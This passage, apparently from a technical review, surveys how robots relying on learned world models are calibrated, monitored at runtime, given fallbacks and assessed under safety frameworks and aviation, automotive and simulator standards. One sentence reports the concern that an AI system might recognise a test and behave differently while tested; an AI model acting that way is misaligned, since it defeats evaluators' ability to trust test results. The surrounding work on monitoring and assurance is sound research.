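UNISafe reduced failures in more realistic tasks. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three, the robot's controller failed 41% of the time. A filter that accounted only for failures in its training data reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. However, UNISafe overrode the controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the simpler filter, and left 8% of the attempts unfinished. The researchers also tested a real Franka arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had made the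 tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the simpler filter did. The researchers say their statistical assurance covers only the system's detection component.

In LUCID, the detector has a different job, so its mistakes have different effects. If it accepts an impossible state, the robot becomes too cautious. If it rejects a real outcome because the training data contained nothing similar, the robot doesn't prepare for that outcome. Calibration limits how often the detector wrongly rejects familiar outcomes, but sets no limit for new ones, such as an egg sticking to the spatula for the first time.

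### Facts that the latent state leaves out

A model with a small prediction error can also miss the one fact that matters for safety. Kim and colleagues showed this with a robot that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and infrared images, using 180 of their own recordings. In 20 trials each, the safety filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the filter with only the camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

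To measure how much an image reveals about safety, Kim and colleagues estimated how much it reduces uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. Camera images removed about 22% of that uncertainty, and infrared images removed 80%. Ordinary accuracy made the camera images look much more informative than this. A simple classifier using them was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was only 63%.

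The camera-only model also mispredicted the effect of lifting the pan. It often predicted that the wax would overheat anyway, so its predictions gave the filter no basis for choosing to lift. When the two models disagreed about whether a sequence of 16 actions would end safely, the camera-only model was right in only 6.5% of cases.

A calibrated error set in latent space could miss this problem because it compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the next image. If neither contains the temperature, the two can agree while the wax burns. Measuring errors in physical units is safer. If the arm's camera can't show that a glass is wet, the measured errors in centimetres will be larger, and the planner's safety margin will grow to match.

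Training on infrared images can help even if the robot won't have an infrared camera when deployed. Kim and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct infrared images from camera images alone, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting cools the wax, but the camera images didn't show the temperature, so its filter lifted the pan earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter with infrared.

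In the rice-pouring experiment, where the camera couldn't show whether the bottle was full, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the motions that spilled rice. With a touch sensor, the model predicted a probability that low for only one motion that spilled.

### How errors grow over a longer plan

Even when the sensors show everything relevant, small errors can make a long plan useless. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most d, and the learned model multiplies any existing deviation by at most a at each step. After k steps without correction, the total deviation is at most

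d · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = d · (aᵏ − 1) / (a − 1).

With a d of 2 millimetres and an a of 1.2, the bound stays below 2 centimetres for six steps. Halving the one-step error extends this to only eight steps, because the growth is exponential. If the robot's corrections reduce a to 0.8, the bound never exceeds 1 centimetre, however long the plan. Better corrections can therefore help more than better predictions. But a modest value of a can't describe a glass about to tip over, because a tiny difference in the push can determine whether it falls.

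Nath and colleagues' results show that low one-step error is not enough for planning. When they trained their model for the two-joint arm on one-step predictions, its success rate in tests without safety constraints was 24.5%. Training on sequences of five predictions, with the same planner, raised the success rate to 83.5%.

The safe planner looks only five or ten steps ahead, which is between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds at the rate of the recordings. It makes a new plan at every step, but the theorem covers each plan separately. If a ten-step plan is allowed a 10% chance of failure, each step can fail with a probability of 1%. Over 100 steps, those probabilities add up to 100%, so the union bound gives no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a safe plan will exist at the next step, so the robot needs a safe way to stop.

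Guarantees that cover more steps also require more validation data. To divide a failure probability δ over T steps, testers need at least T/δ − 1 calibration errors, or the error set becomes infinite. Ten steps with δ = 10% require 99 errors, while 1,000 steps with δ = 0.1% require almost a million. Calibrating on whole runs, as Seo and Bajcsy do, avoids dividing δ, but each calibration run must then be as long as the runs the guarantee covers.

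### Applying the method to a pretrained network

In all four studies, the researchers themselves trained the part of the world model that predicts the effects of actions, so none of these experiments tested a predictor that someone else had trained on undisclosed data. The egg and rice experiments come closest, because their dynamics models used DINOv3, a frozen pretrained image encoder. Nath and colleagues also ran DINO-WM, which has a frozen encoder from the same family, but only as a comparison in tests without error sets.

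The calibration would work the same way for a network whose training data are unknown, since it uses only measured errors. The planning is harder to transfer. Nath and colleagues need the predictor's gradients to calculate how deviations spread, and they work with latent states of 10 or 24 numbers that they trained to follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. A large video generator produces whole frames, and if it runs only on its developer's servers, users can't obtain its gradients directly. Seo and Bajcsy note that LUCID doesn't directly apply to video models based on diffusion, a method that generates video by gradually removing noise, because LUCID needs an explicit probability distribution over next states.

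The arm's simpler planner needs none of this. It treats the video network as a black box, predicts one push at a time, and checks a margin in centimetres. This works because a mug, unlike a sliding egg or a pan of hot wax, stays where it is while the arm takes another image.

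## Monitoring predictions during operation

Before each push by the arm, the network predicts where the mug will stop, and afterward the camera shows where it stopped. If the distance between the two positions exceeds a threshold, the runtime monitor switches to a simpler fallback controller. The measured distances include any effect of the planner's choices, but each is available only after the push.

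### Safe while the assumptions hold

A safety proof that depends on a world model is conditional. If the predictions are accurate enough, every object stays on the table. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a monitor to guarantees of this kind. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee, the monitored system should satisfy

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm).

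For the arm, A says that no error exceeds 2 centimetres.

In other systems it is harder to work out what to monitor. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method that derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the highest level allowed, f the flow into the tank, and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The proof requires every flow to satisfy

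−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

so that the level can't pass m before the next decision. With 9 litres in a 10-litre tank and a decision at least every 2 seconds, the controller may let in at most half a litre per second.

Checking directly whether the level is above m would be simpler, but by then the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex therefore produces three earlier checks:

- The controller monitor checks each chosen flow before the valves move, and replaces a forbidden one.
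- The model monitor checks whether the new level equals x + f·t, where t is the time since the last decision. In practice it allows some slack for sensor error.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a deviation from the model, up to a stated size, could make the next state unsafe.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, says that the new state "inherits the safety proof".

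A failed model check means that the proof no longer applies. The tank is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor passed one step earlier and the deviation stayed within its bound. If the deviation has no bound, no guarantee is possible. A follow-up, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), proves that the system can recover from a bad command, because the monitor replaces the command before it takes effect. The system can recover from a bad physical outcome only if the fallback starts when the deviation begins, but the monitor detects the deviation only after that.

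The arm's planner already works as a prediction monitor with a bound of 2 centimetres. The runtime check confirms that past pushes stayed within the bound, but confidence in the next push still depends on the estimate from testing. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar division for verified robot controllers, whose safety then depends on how faithfully the model describes the physical environment. That model is one short equation for the tank and a network with billions of parameters for the arm.

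A monitor can also miss violations that don't show up in its inputs. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a program that calculates distances from a list of GPS points, one per line. If the line breaks disappear, one version of the program reads only the first point and calculates the wrong distance, but no check fails. The arm's monitor has a similar weakness if it uses the same software to find the mug in both the predicted and real frames. If the software wrongly identifies a reflection as the mug in both, the monitor may detect no error.

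### Checking a network's output before anything moves

Some monitors can act earlier. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

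Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out of the analysis. They used models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, however wrong those estimates were. The monitor tracks the estimates and aborts the run if the next one doesn't continue a safe sequence.

The monitor does this without access to the aircraft's true position. In the model, the starting position is known and every estimate leads to a known command, so the monitor can track where the aircraft should be. The monitors are also small. For a network with 303 possible outputs, the monitor needed 301 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709.

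This guarantee covers any network and any training data, but it depends on the motion model, so a skidding tyre could invalidate it. The monitor also interrupts the aircraft often. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the chance of an abort tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. In one of their models, when the aircraft was more than 2.7 metres left of the line, the network placed it in the central band 68% of the time.

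The method suits networks that estimate the current state. The arm's network instead predicts how a mug will move, and Păsăreanu and colleagues used a trusted model for that kind of prediction.

### What the fallback must guarantee

An alarm helps only if the fallback is safe, which requires a separate proof. That proof has to cover every state in which the monitor might hand over control, including states the system reaches during the monitor's detection delay. It also can't rely on predictions from the component that has just failed.

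Mitsch and Platzer require the fallback to choose only actions that the verified controller would allow in the current state. In one example, an aircraft can avoid another by flying in a circle, but only while their positions and speeds leave enough room. The system must therefore stay in states from which the fallback still works, which are only some of the states that are currently safe.

Stopping the arm is a good fallback when the object is a mug standing on a table. Stopping would be a bad fallback for the robot that Kim and colleagues tested with a pan of hot wax, because that robot had to lift the pan to prevent overheating. Even the arm could leave a tilted glass without support if it stopped halfway through a push.

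### Combining several monitors

The arm's proof may depend on several assumptions, for example that the camera hasn't moved and the table is dry. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that it holds. They adjust each monitor on validation data so that assumptions rated at 90% hold about 90% of the time. Then they combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof.

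If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply their probabilities. A 95% chance that the camera is in place and a 90% chance that the table is dry give a combined confidence of 85.5%. This treats the two as independent, but this assumption makes little difference here, because the union bound guarantees at least 85% without it.

Independence matters far more when the proof needs only one of two assumptions, such as at least one working camera. If each camera has a 95% probability of working, the probability that at least one works is 99.75% if they fail independently, but only 95% if they always fail together because the same glare blinds both. Two monitors that use the same pretrained network can also fail together.

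Even perfectly calibrated monitors can produce a misleading product. If the product is 50%, each monitor must have reported at least 50%, but Ruchkin and colleagues can guarantee only a 25% probability that both assumptions hold. Their bound therefore allows the product to be 25 percentage points too high, even with further independence conditions.

The tests used a car that had to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline. For the car, the two monitors' estimates differed from the true frequency of safe runs by 29 and 24 percentage points on average, and the product of the two estimates differed by 13. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors were off by 11 and 24 points and the product by 11. The product overstated safety by at most about 18 points in both systems. An estimate this rough can help an operator decide when to slow down, but it can't replace an error rate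 of 0.1% in a proof.

### Adjusting the margin after every push

If the network's errors grow during operation, a margin fixed in advance becomes too small. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin after every observation. Let α be the share of misses that users will accept, where a miss is an outcome outside the prediction set. At step t, the method sets the radius so that a share 1 − αₜ of the earlier errors would fall inside it. It starts with αₜ equal to α and then applies the rule

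αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With an α of 10% and a λ of 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next circle. Each success raises it by 0.005.

After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT).

Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that this bound holds regardless of how the data arise. It still holds if the planner changes or the table gets wet, which is a great advantage over ordinary conformal prediction. Over 1,000 pushes, the share of misses must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%.

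But the bound covers only the average, so it allows up to 119 misses without limiting when they happen. After errors have been shrinking for a long time, αₜ may be close to 1 and the circle very small. If errors then jump, the arm can miss 23 times in a row before the circle becomes infinite. With a λ of 0.005, it can miss more than 200 times in a row. The rule also counts all misses equally, whether they involve a mug in the middle of the table or a glass at the edge.

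The method works poorly at the low error rates that a safety proof needs. With an α of 0.1% and a λ of 0.05, a single miss at the start makes αₜ negative, and the circle stays infinite until almost 1,000 more predictions succeed. The planner can't accept a push with an infinite circle, so the arm would stop pushing and the circle would never become finite again. Engineers could cap the radius, but then the bound no longer holds for every possible sequence of errors. Even without a cap, the bound guarantees a miss rate of at most 0.2% only after about 21,000 pushes.

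### Tests for gradual drift

Engineers may also want to know when the network has become less accurate overall, for example because the gripper is wearing out. Ruchkin and colleagues relate this to change detection, an older problem in statistics. A standard solution is the cumulative sum test, which adds up evidence of a change over successive pushes.

Suppose 1% of errors exceeded 1 centimetre during testing, and engineers want an alarm if that share rises to 10%. They can keep a score that starts at zero. Each error above 1 centimetre adds ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30. Each smaller error adds ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.095, but the score never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h.

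If the pushes are independent and nothing has changed, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ pushes. After a change to 10%, the score rises by about 0.145 per push on average, so the alarm comes after roughly h/0.145 pushes.

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | At least 1,000 pushes | About 50 pushes |
| 13.8 | At least 1 million pushes | About 100 pushes |

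Doubling the delay makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer, so the test is efficient. But the arm makes about five errors above 1 centimetre before the first threshold triggers an alarm, which is acceptable for errors in the middle of the table.

Small changes in a low error rate take much longer to detect. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with the lower threshold takes more than 10,000 pushes on average to detect the change. By then the arm could have finished a hundred runs of 100 pushes at twice the error rate assumed in the proof.

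### A monitor built on NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on a pretrained component, NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, which compresses video. They added a small world model with fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters and trained it only on successful runs. As its score, the monitor can use either the world model's uncertainty about the next state or the difference between its prediction and what the cameras then show.

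The monitor was first tested on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. The uncertainty scores were generally higher in 2,048 failed runs than in 512 normal ones. In the failed runs, the block had a different colour, half its normal friction or no friction at all.

The harder test used recordings of a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. In most failures, the robot dropped the cable. Ward and colleagues used successful runs to set the thresholds, aiming for at most 15% false alarms. The table shows the share of runs that each method classified correctly, averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs.

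| Method | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| logpZO, a learned model of how likely normal data are | 86.8% | 91.3% |
| Similarity to known safe data | 80.7% | 55.2% |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 80.6% | 45.8% |
| Distance to clusters of earlier data | 66.9% | 34.4% |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7% | 25.3% |

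These results are promising but rest on very few recordings. Only nine runs failed, and even if the monitor had caught all nine every time, the true share of missed failures could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Seven successful runs set each threshold, and the share of other successful runs that passed varied widely depending on which seven were used. As with other detectors calibrated only on familiar examples, the procedure limits false alarms but not missed failures.

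The table also doesn't show whether the alarms came in time. Ward and colleagues counted a failure as detected if the score passed the threshold at any point in the run, even after the cable had fallen. In the one failure they illustrate, uncertainty rose sharply before the drop. But the monitor smooths its score over 50 samples, which adds delay. Those samples cover about 0.8 seconds at 60 samples per second, though the delay should be shorter because the smoothing gives recent samples the most weight.

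### When the world model is confidently wrong

In Ward and colleagues' experiment, uncertainty was a better warning sign than prediction error. Cao and Bansal found the opposite in a simulation of a car driving among obstacles. They trained a world model on normal driving, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement between several trained predictors stayed low in the zone because they all made the same mistake, but the difference between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered.

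Cao and Bansal use this difference to adjust a safety filter. After each step, their method uses adaptive conformal inference to update a radius around the next predicted state. It then searches inside the radius for the most dangerous state. If that state is too risky, a fallback policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the filter intervened early enough for the car to avoid an obstacle, while the car crashed with the three filters they compared it with.

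They also tested the filters on a real Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, the arm replayed recorded movements, half of them from failed throws. When the movement included a sudden jerk, the new filter and UNISafe, the filter based on disagreement, still prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When they delayed the world model's camera images by ten steps, or about 0.7 seconds, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

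Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is weak at the settings they used on the real arm. For a ten-second run, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error stays inside the radius in at least 44% of the steps. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can make them differ.

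The researchers trained the fallback policy inside the same world model whose errors the filter detects, so if the model is wrong about how the tomato moves, the fallback may be wrong too. The fallback often worked in their tests, but a safety proof would need one supported by evidence independent of that model.

### Forecasting danger several steps ahead

A monitor that predicts trouble leaves more time to respond than one that only detects errors after they occur. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a system that forecasts whether a camera-controlled vehicle will still be safe a set number of frames later. One version compresses recent images, predicts how the compressed states will develop, and estimates the probability that the predicted state is safe.

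To calibrate these probabilities, Mao and colleagues sort the forecasts into groups of similar values. Within each group, they repeatedly draw samples and compare the average forecast with the share of cases that turned out safe. They then use conformal prediction to calculate an error margin for the group. A forecast of 95% with a margin of 3 points means that about 92–98% of cases with similar forecasts are safe.

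The guarantee covers averages within a group, so it gives little assurance about any single run. It also requires every example to come from an independent run, and it applies to the data set that the researchers divided into groups. In tests on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical racing car, predicting future states and then using them to estimate safety worked better over long horizons than estimating safety directly from images. Calibrated probabilities were also easier to predict than yes-or-no answers.

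The forecasts are most useful as early warnings. If the forecast gives a car a 70% chance of staying on the track, the car can slow down before anything goes wrong. But the forecast comes from another learned model, so it can be wrong about a new kind of danger, just as the world model can.

### When the alarm comes too late

During a push, the arm's monitor can compare each predicted frame with the real one. If an object falls 0.3 seconds after the first wrong prediction and the monitor takes 0.4 seconds to detect the error, it detects the error too late to prevent the fall.

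Engineers can make the monitor faster, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose the camera takes 15 images per second, the monitor waits for several bad frames in a row before raising an alarm, and blur or glare makes 5% of good frames look bad, independently of one another.

| Bad frames required | Detection time | Time left before the fall | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
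| 2 | 0.13 s | 0.17 s | 28 seconds |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 0.27 s | 0.03 s | 3 hours |
| 6 | 0.40 s | None | 52 days |

The arm also needs time to brake. If that takes 0.15 seconds, only the two-frame rule is fast enough, and its false alarms would stop the arm about once every 28 seconds of movement. A faster camera would shorten the delay, but glare often lasts for many frames, so the false alarms would no longer be independent. Pushing more slowly is probably better, because it gives the monitor more time before an object reaches the edge. An alarm still won't help if the mug keeps sliding after the arm stops.

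### Which hazards a monitor can catch

Monitoring works best for problems that develop gradually. Suppose the planner keeps objects 5 centimetres from the edge, and the monitor stops the arm after any error above 2 centimetres. Objects can then fall only if an error exceeds 5 centimetres. If the gripper wears down until 10% of errors exceed 2 centimetres and 0.5% exceed 5, the first error to trigger the alarm has a 5% chance of being large enough to cause a fall. Without the monitor, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 pushes is more than 99%.

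If a glass either slides normally or tips over, almost every prediction error above 2 centimetres may also be above 5. There are then few smaller errors for the monitor to detect before a large one occurs, so the monitor provides little protection.

The harm also has to be reversible, or the fallback must be able to prevent it after the first error. A robot arm that leaves a mug 3 centimetres from its target can push it into place. If the arm breaks a glass, detecting the error can only help protect other glasses.

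Finally, the sensors must show the error, which an ordinary camera could not do for the overheating wax or the full bottle.

Monitoring can therefore make the arm much safer when the gripper is worn, the camera has shifted or the table is dusty. A wet glass near the edge has to be protected before the arm pushes it, either by a wider margin that testers have validated on wet glasses or by a rule that tells the arm not to touch them.

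## What safety frameworks and standards accept as evidence

Engineers who have tested the arm's network, planner and monitor must still persuade others that the arm is safe enough to use. They do this with a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. Researchers who study safety proofs disagree about whether a tested black box can be part of one. Regulators mostly ask practical questions, such as what data the network learned from and where it will operate.

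Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) argues that a learned environment has to be validated before use, because an error in it can spread to every system trained in it and every certification that relies on it. For example, if ten manufacturers build on the same frozen video network, an error in how it represents wet glass could undermine all ten safety cases.

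### Whether a tested black box counts as guaranteed safe

Dalrymple and colleagues' argument against relying on tests is strongest when someone is trying to cause a failure. A person who wants the arm to break a glass can search for pushes that the network gets wrong, and 3,000 random pushes are poor evidence about what such a search would find. They also point out that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently while being tested, though this applies more to capable AI agents than to a network that predicts where mugs will stop.

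Yet their ranking of world models includes trained black-box simulators, at level 1, so the arm's video network qualifies as a world model. The ranking describes how much safety each kind of model would give if it worked, so it doesn't settle whether the whole system is guaranteed safe. Evidence that a black box works has to come from tests, so the guarantee can't be stronger than the tests.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it aims for models that humans can audit instead of black boxes. But one of her examples is close to a tested black box. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in a simulation fitted to data, and approximated the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs. The approximation has no certified error bound. Ammann considers it good enough for beating most people,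 and suggests that a runtime monitor could switch to a backup controller if real data deviated from it. Engineers can inspect this approximation more easily than a video network, but they still have to measure its accuracy.

### Whether a proof about a model applies to the world

Ammann is responding to an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification. Dickson argues that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain approximation of the world. One of his examples is Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software would run as designed, but their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

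In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the amount of science that some proposals would need, comparing the biological modelling involved to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. It may leave a quantity open, as long as everything in it is true. For example, a model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that claim is correct and the specification allows any temperature below 50, the proof doesn't need the exact value. This also reduces the need for complete measurements of the starting conditions, which Dickson considers unrealistic for most serious AI risks.

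The arm's planner already works this way, since it assumes only that the mug will stop within 2 centimetres of the predicted place. But the proof can't establish that assumption, so testers have to support it by pushing the mug and measuring where it stops.

Dickson is therefore right that the link between the model and the world can only be established empirically, whatever a verifier later proves. This is also true of friction equations, but engineers have tested those in many other settings.

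Ammann also allows for guarantees that fall between complete certainty and mere estimates. A proof that the chance of an accident is at most 1%, relative to a model, would count as a guarantee. The arm's result has this form, but it holds only if the measured error rate is also correct.

A critic quoted in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". The critic likes the idea of runtime monitoring but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That objection is fair for an unconditional guarantee, but when the guarantee depends on accurate predictions, a monitor is useful because it checks whether they are still accurate.

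Some specialists in safety assurance take a stricter position than the framework does. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a "dependability perspective" on systems such as autonomous cars. These systems need an accurate model of their surroundings, but on this view nobody can assure the accuracy of a machine-learned model. To satisfy this view, a safety case would have to hold even when the network is wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues' work on a monitor for a taxiing aircraft comes close, because their analysis allowed the network to make any error and relied on a separate model of the aircraft's motion.

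### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this framework since 2024. It originally planned to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that blocks any action it can't verify is safe.

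The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had planned to fund a team developing specialised AI for the framework, but now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without that work. ARIA cancelled the selection of the team and broadened its work on mathematical tools. The programme had focused mainly on controlling physical systems, and now added software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

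In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann, by then programme director, reports that £18 million moved to the tools. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

This means the programme's first applications avoid the hardest part of the world-model problem. A firewall's code is already a formal object, so a verifier doesn't need a video network to predict what the code will do. The programme still aims to cover physical systems such as energy grids. For these, the thesis calls for modelling languages that can express both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

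The thesis lists runtime checks of observations against the mathematical model as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection behind the proof, rather than as a replacement for auditing the model. In the planned proof database, every stored theorem would be true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. A measured error rate for the arm's network isn't a theorem, so it could enter such a proof only as an assumption. The thesis calls for new tools to help people audit assumptions by finding edge cases and counterexamples.

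The thesis also notes that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them. For the arm, the safety case would have to identify the exact weights and settings the testers used, which is difficult if the developer runs the network remotely.

### Which claims about world models have direct evidence

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 works and classified individual results by what was tested and what was measured. An experiment could test a learned world model itself, a neighbouring component such as a controller, or a whole system without isolating the model's contribution. It could measure predictions, plans, executed behaviour or continued operation. A held-out test of the arm's network would be direct evidence about predictions, but it wouldn't measure how often objects fall.

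The table gives some of the claims for which they found direct evidence.

| Claim | What the experiments measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model error varies between training environments | Predictions and behaviour in the tested tasks | Coverage of rare hazards, and accident rates |
| Unreliable uncertainty estimates can harm planning | Predictions and behaviour | Whether estimates are reliable for rare hazards or for the plans a planner selects |
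| Physical robots can learn tasks with a world model | Behaviour on real robots | Whether the robots explore more safely |
| A world model can predict which space around a car will be occupied | Predictions and offline plans | Safety when driving among people who react |
| Prediction errors can reveal anomalies during operation | Detection, including on physical systems | Recovery and long-term reliability |

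Wang and colleagues conclude that direct safety evidence is much sparser than evidence from neighbouring fields such as control and robotics. The largest gap they found in evidence from operation is that researchers rarely test a series of updates, even though a single update can change a model's predictions, its ranking of plans and the right threshold for its monitor at once. The review is not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant experiments.

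To connect predictions with decisions, they recommend comparing the same candidate plans in the learned model and in an independent reference, such as a simulator. Let τ̂ be the plan that the learned model selects, τ* the best acceptable plan according to the reference, and U the reference's score. The loss from using the learned model is

U(τ*) − U(τ̂).

Suppose the score is a mug's final distance from the edge of the table. If the best push leaves the mug 11 centimetres from the edge and the push the network chooses leaves it 3 centimetres away, the loss is 8 centimetres. Testers should also count the unsafe pushes that the network labels safe, because a small average loss could hide them. Wang and colleagues present this as a recommendation, not as an established standard.

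They also want benchmark reports to state the model version, the source of the reference outcomes and any checks for overlap with training data. If the training data are undisclosed, testers could instead report that they recorded the test pushes after the network's release.

World models must meet further requirements in safety-critical uses, including stated assumptions, operational boundaries and assurance evidence, according to an article from the University of York. Regulated industries already have documents that set out such requirements in detail.

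### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper (second edition, March 2024). EASA proposed more formal guidance in November 2025. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so a fully autonomous robot would be outside its scope.

EASA asks for "learning assurance" for neural networks, which is evidence about how the developer built and tested them. It does so because engineers can't trace a network's requirements to individual lines of code, as they can with conventional aviation software. The applicant defines an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network should work. For the arm, this might include the objects, surfaces, lighting and lengths of push. The applicant then has to show that the data represent this domain, trace them to their sources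 and keep the test data independent of the training data. EASA also expects quantified evidence that performance will generalise, and further safety assessment using data from operation.

A held-out test could supply the figure for generalisation, but not show where the training data came from or whether they represented the domain. The concept paper allows the reuse of trained models, including commercial ones, but the applicant must check whether the original and new operating domains are compatible and whether the documentation is adequate. Both checks are difficult when the model's developer keeps the training data secret.

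If the evidence about a network is incomplete, EASA allows additional protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. This may be the most realistic option for a model whose training data are unknown, but most of the safety case would then depend on the monitor and the backup.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements older standards on electronic faults and on hazards from working systems that perform inadequately. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard.

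Under the specification, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and define the inputs it must handle. They manage datasets through a lifecycle from requirements to maintenance, and present their evidence in an assurance argument. They also plan safety measures for after release, such as field monitoring.

A company that adapted a pretrained video network for a car could document its own training and test data, but not the original corpus. Assessors would have reason to be cautious if the company argued that extensive tests make up for the missing records. In the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, models that had never trained on strong tropical cyclones still scored well on ordinary weather tests. The company would need separate tests for each important hazard, and would have to explain how it identified the hazards without seeing the corpus.

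### Simulators

Users of simulator standards judge whether a simulation is credible for a particular use. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies to computational models of medical devices. Its users first state the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it. They then assess the risk based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, and they need stronger evidence when the risk is higher.

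If the arm's testers relied on a simulator for all their evidence about wet glasses, the simulator's influence would be high. Evidence from pushes in the middle of a real table would reduce that influence, but the testers would have to explain why that evidence is relevant to glasses near the edge.

V&V 40 doesn't centre on training data because it was written mainly for models with explicit equations. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 guidance uses a similar approach but excludes standalone machine-learning models. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that applies the same risk-based approach to AI in drug development and recommends describing the training data. Testers who replace a physics simulator with a learned one should therefore expect questions about its training data.

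NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, has users rate a model's credibility on several factors. The 2016 revision has eight, each scored from 0 to 4, including validation, the quality and origin of the data behind the model, and the model's history of use. Users also document the limits within which the model is valid. An undisclosed corpus would lower the score for data, but a low score doesn't automatically rule the model out. The people responsible for the decision see the scores and judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

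The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has developed a method for assessing automated driving that combines simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. Assessors also audit the manufacturer's safety management. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself and reports on vehicles in use. If it relies on simulation, it has to validate the simulation tools against physical tests and show that they suit their purpose. The method focuses more on the vehicle's behaviour and the manufacturer's processes than on the origin of a network's training data.

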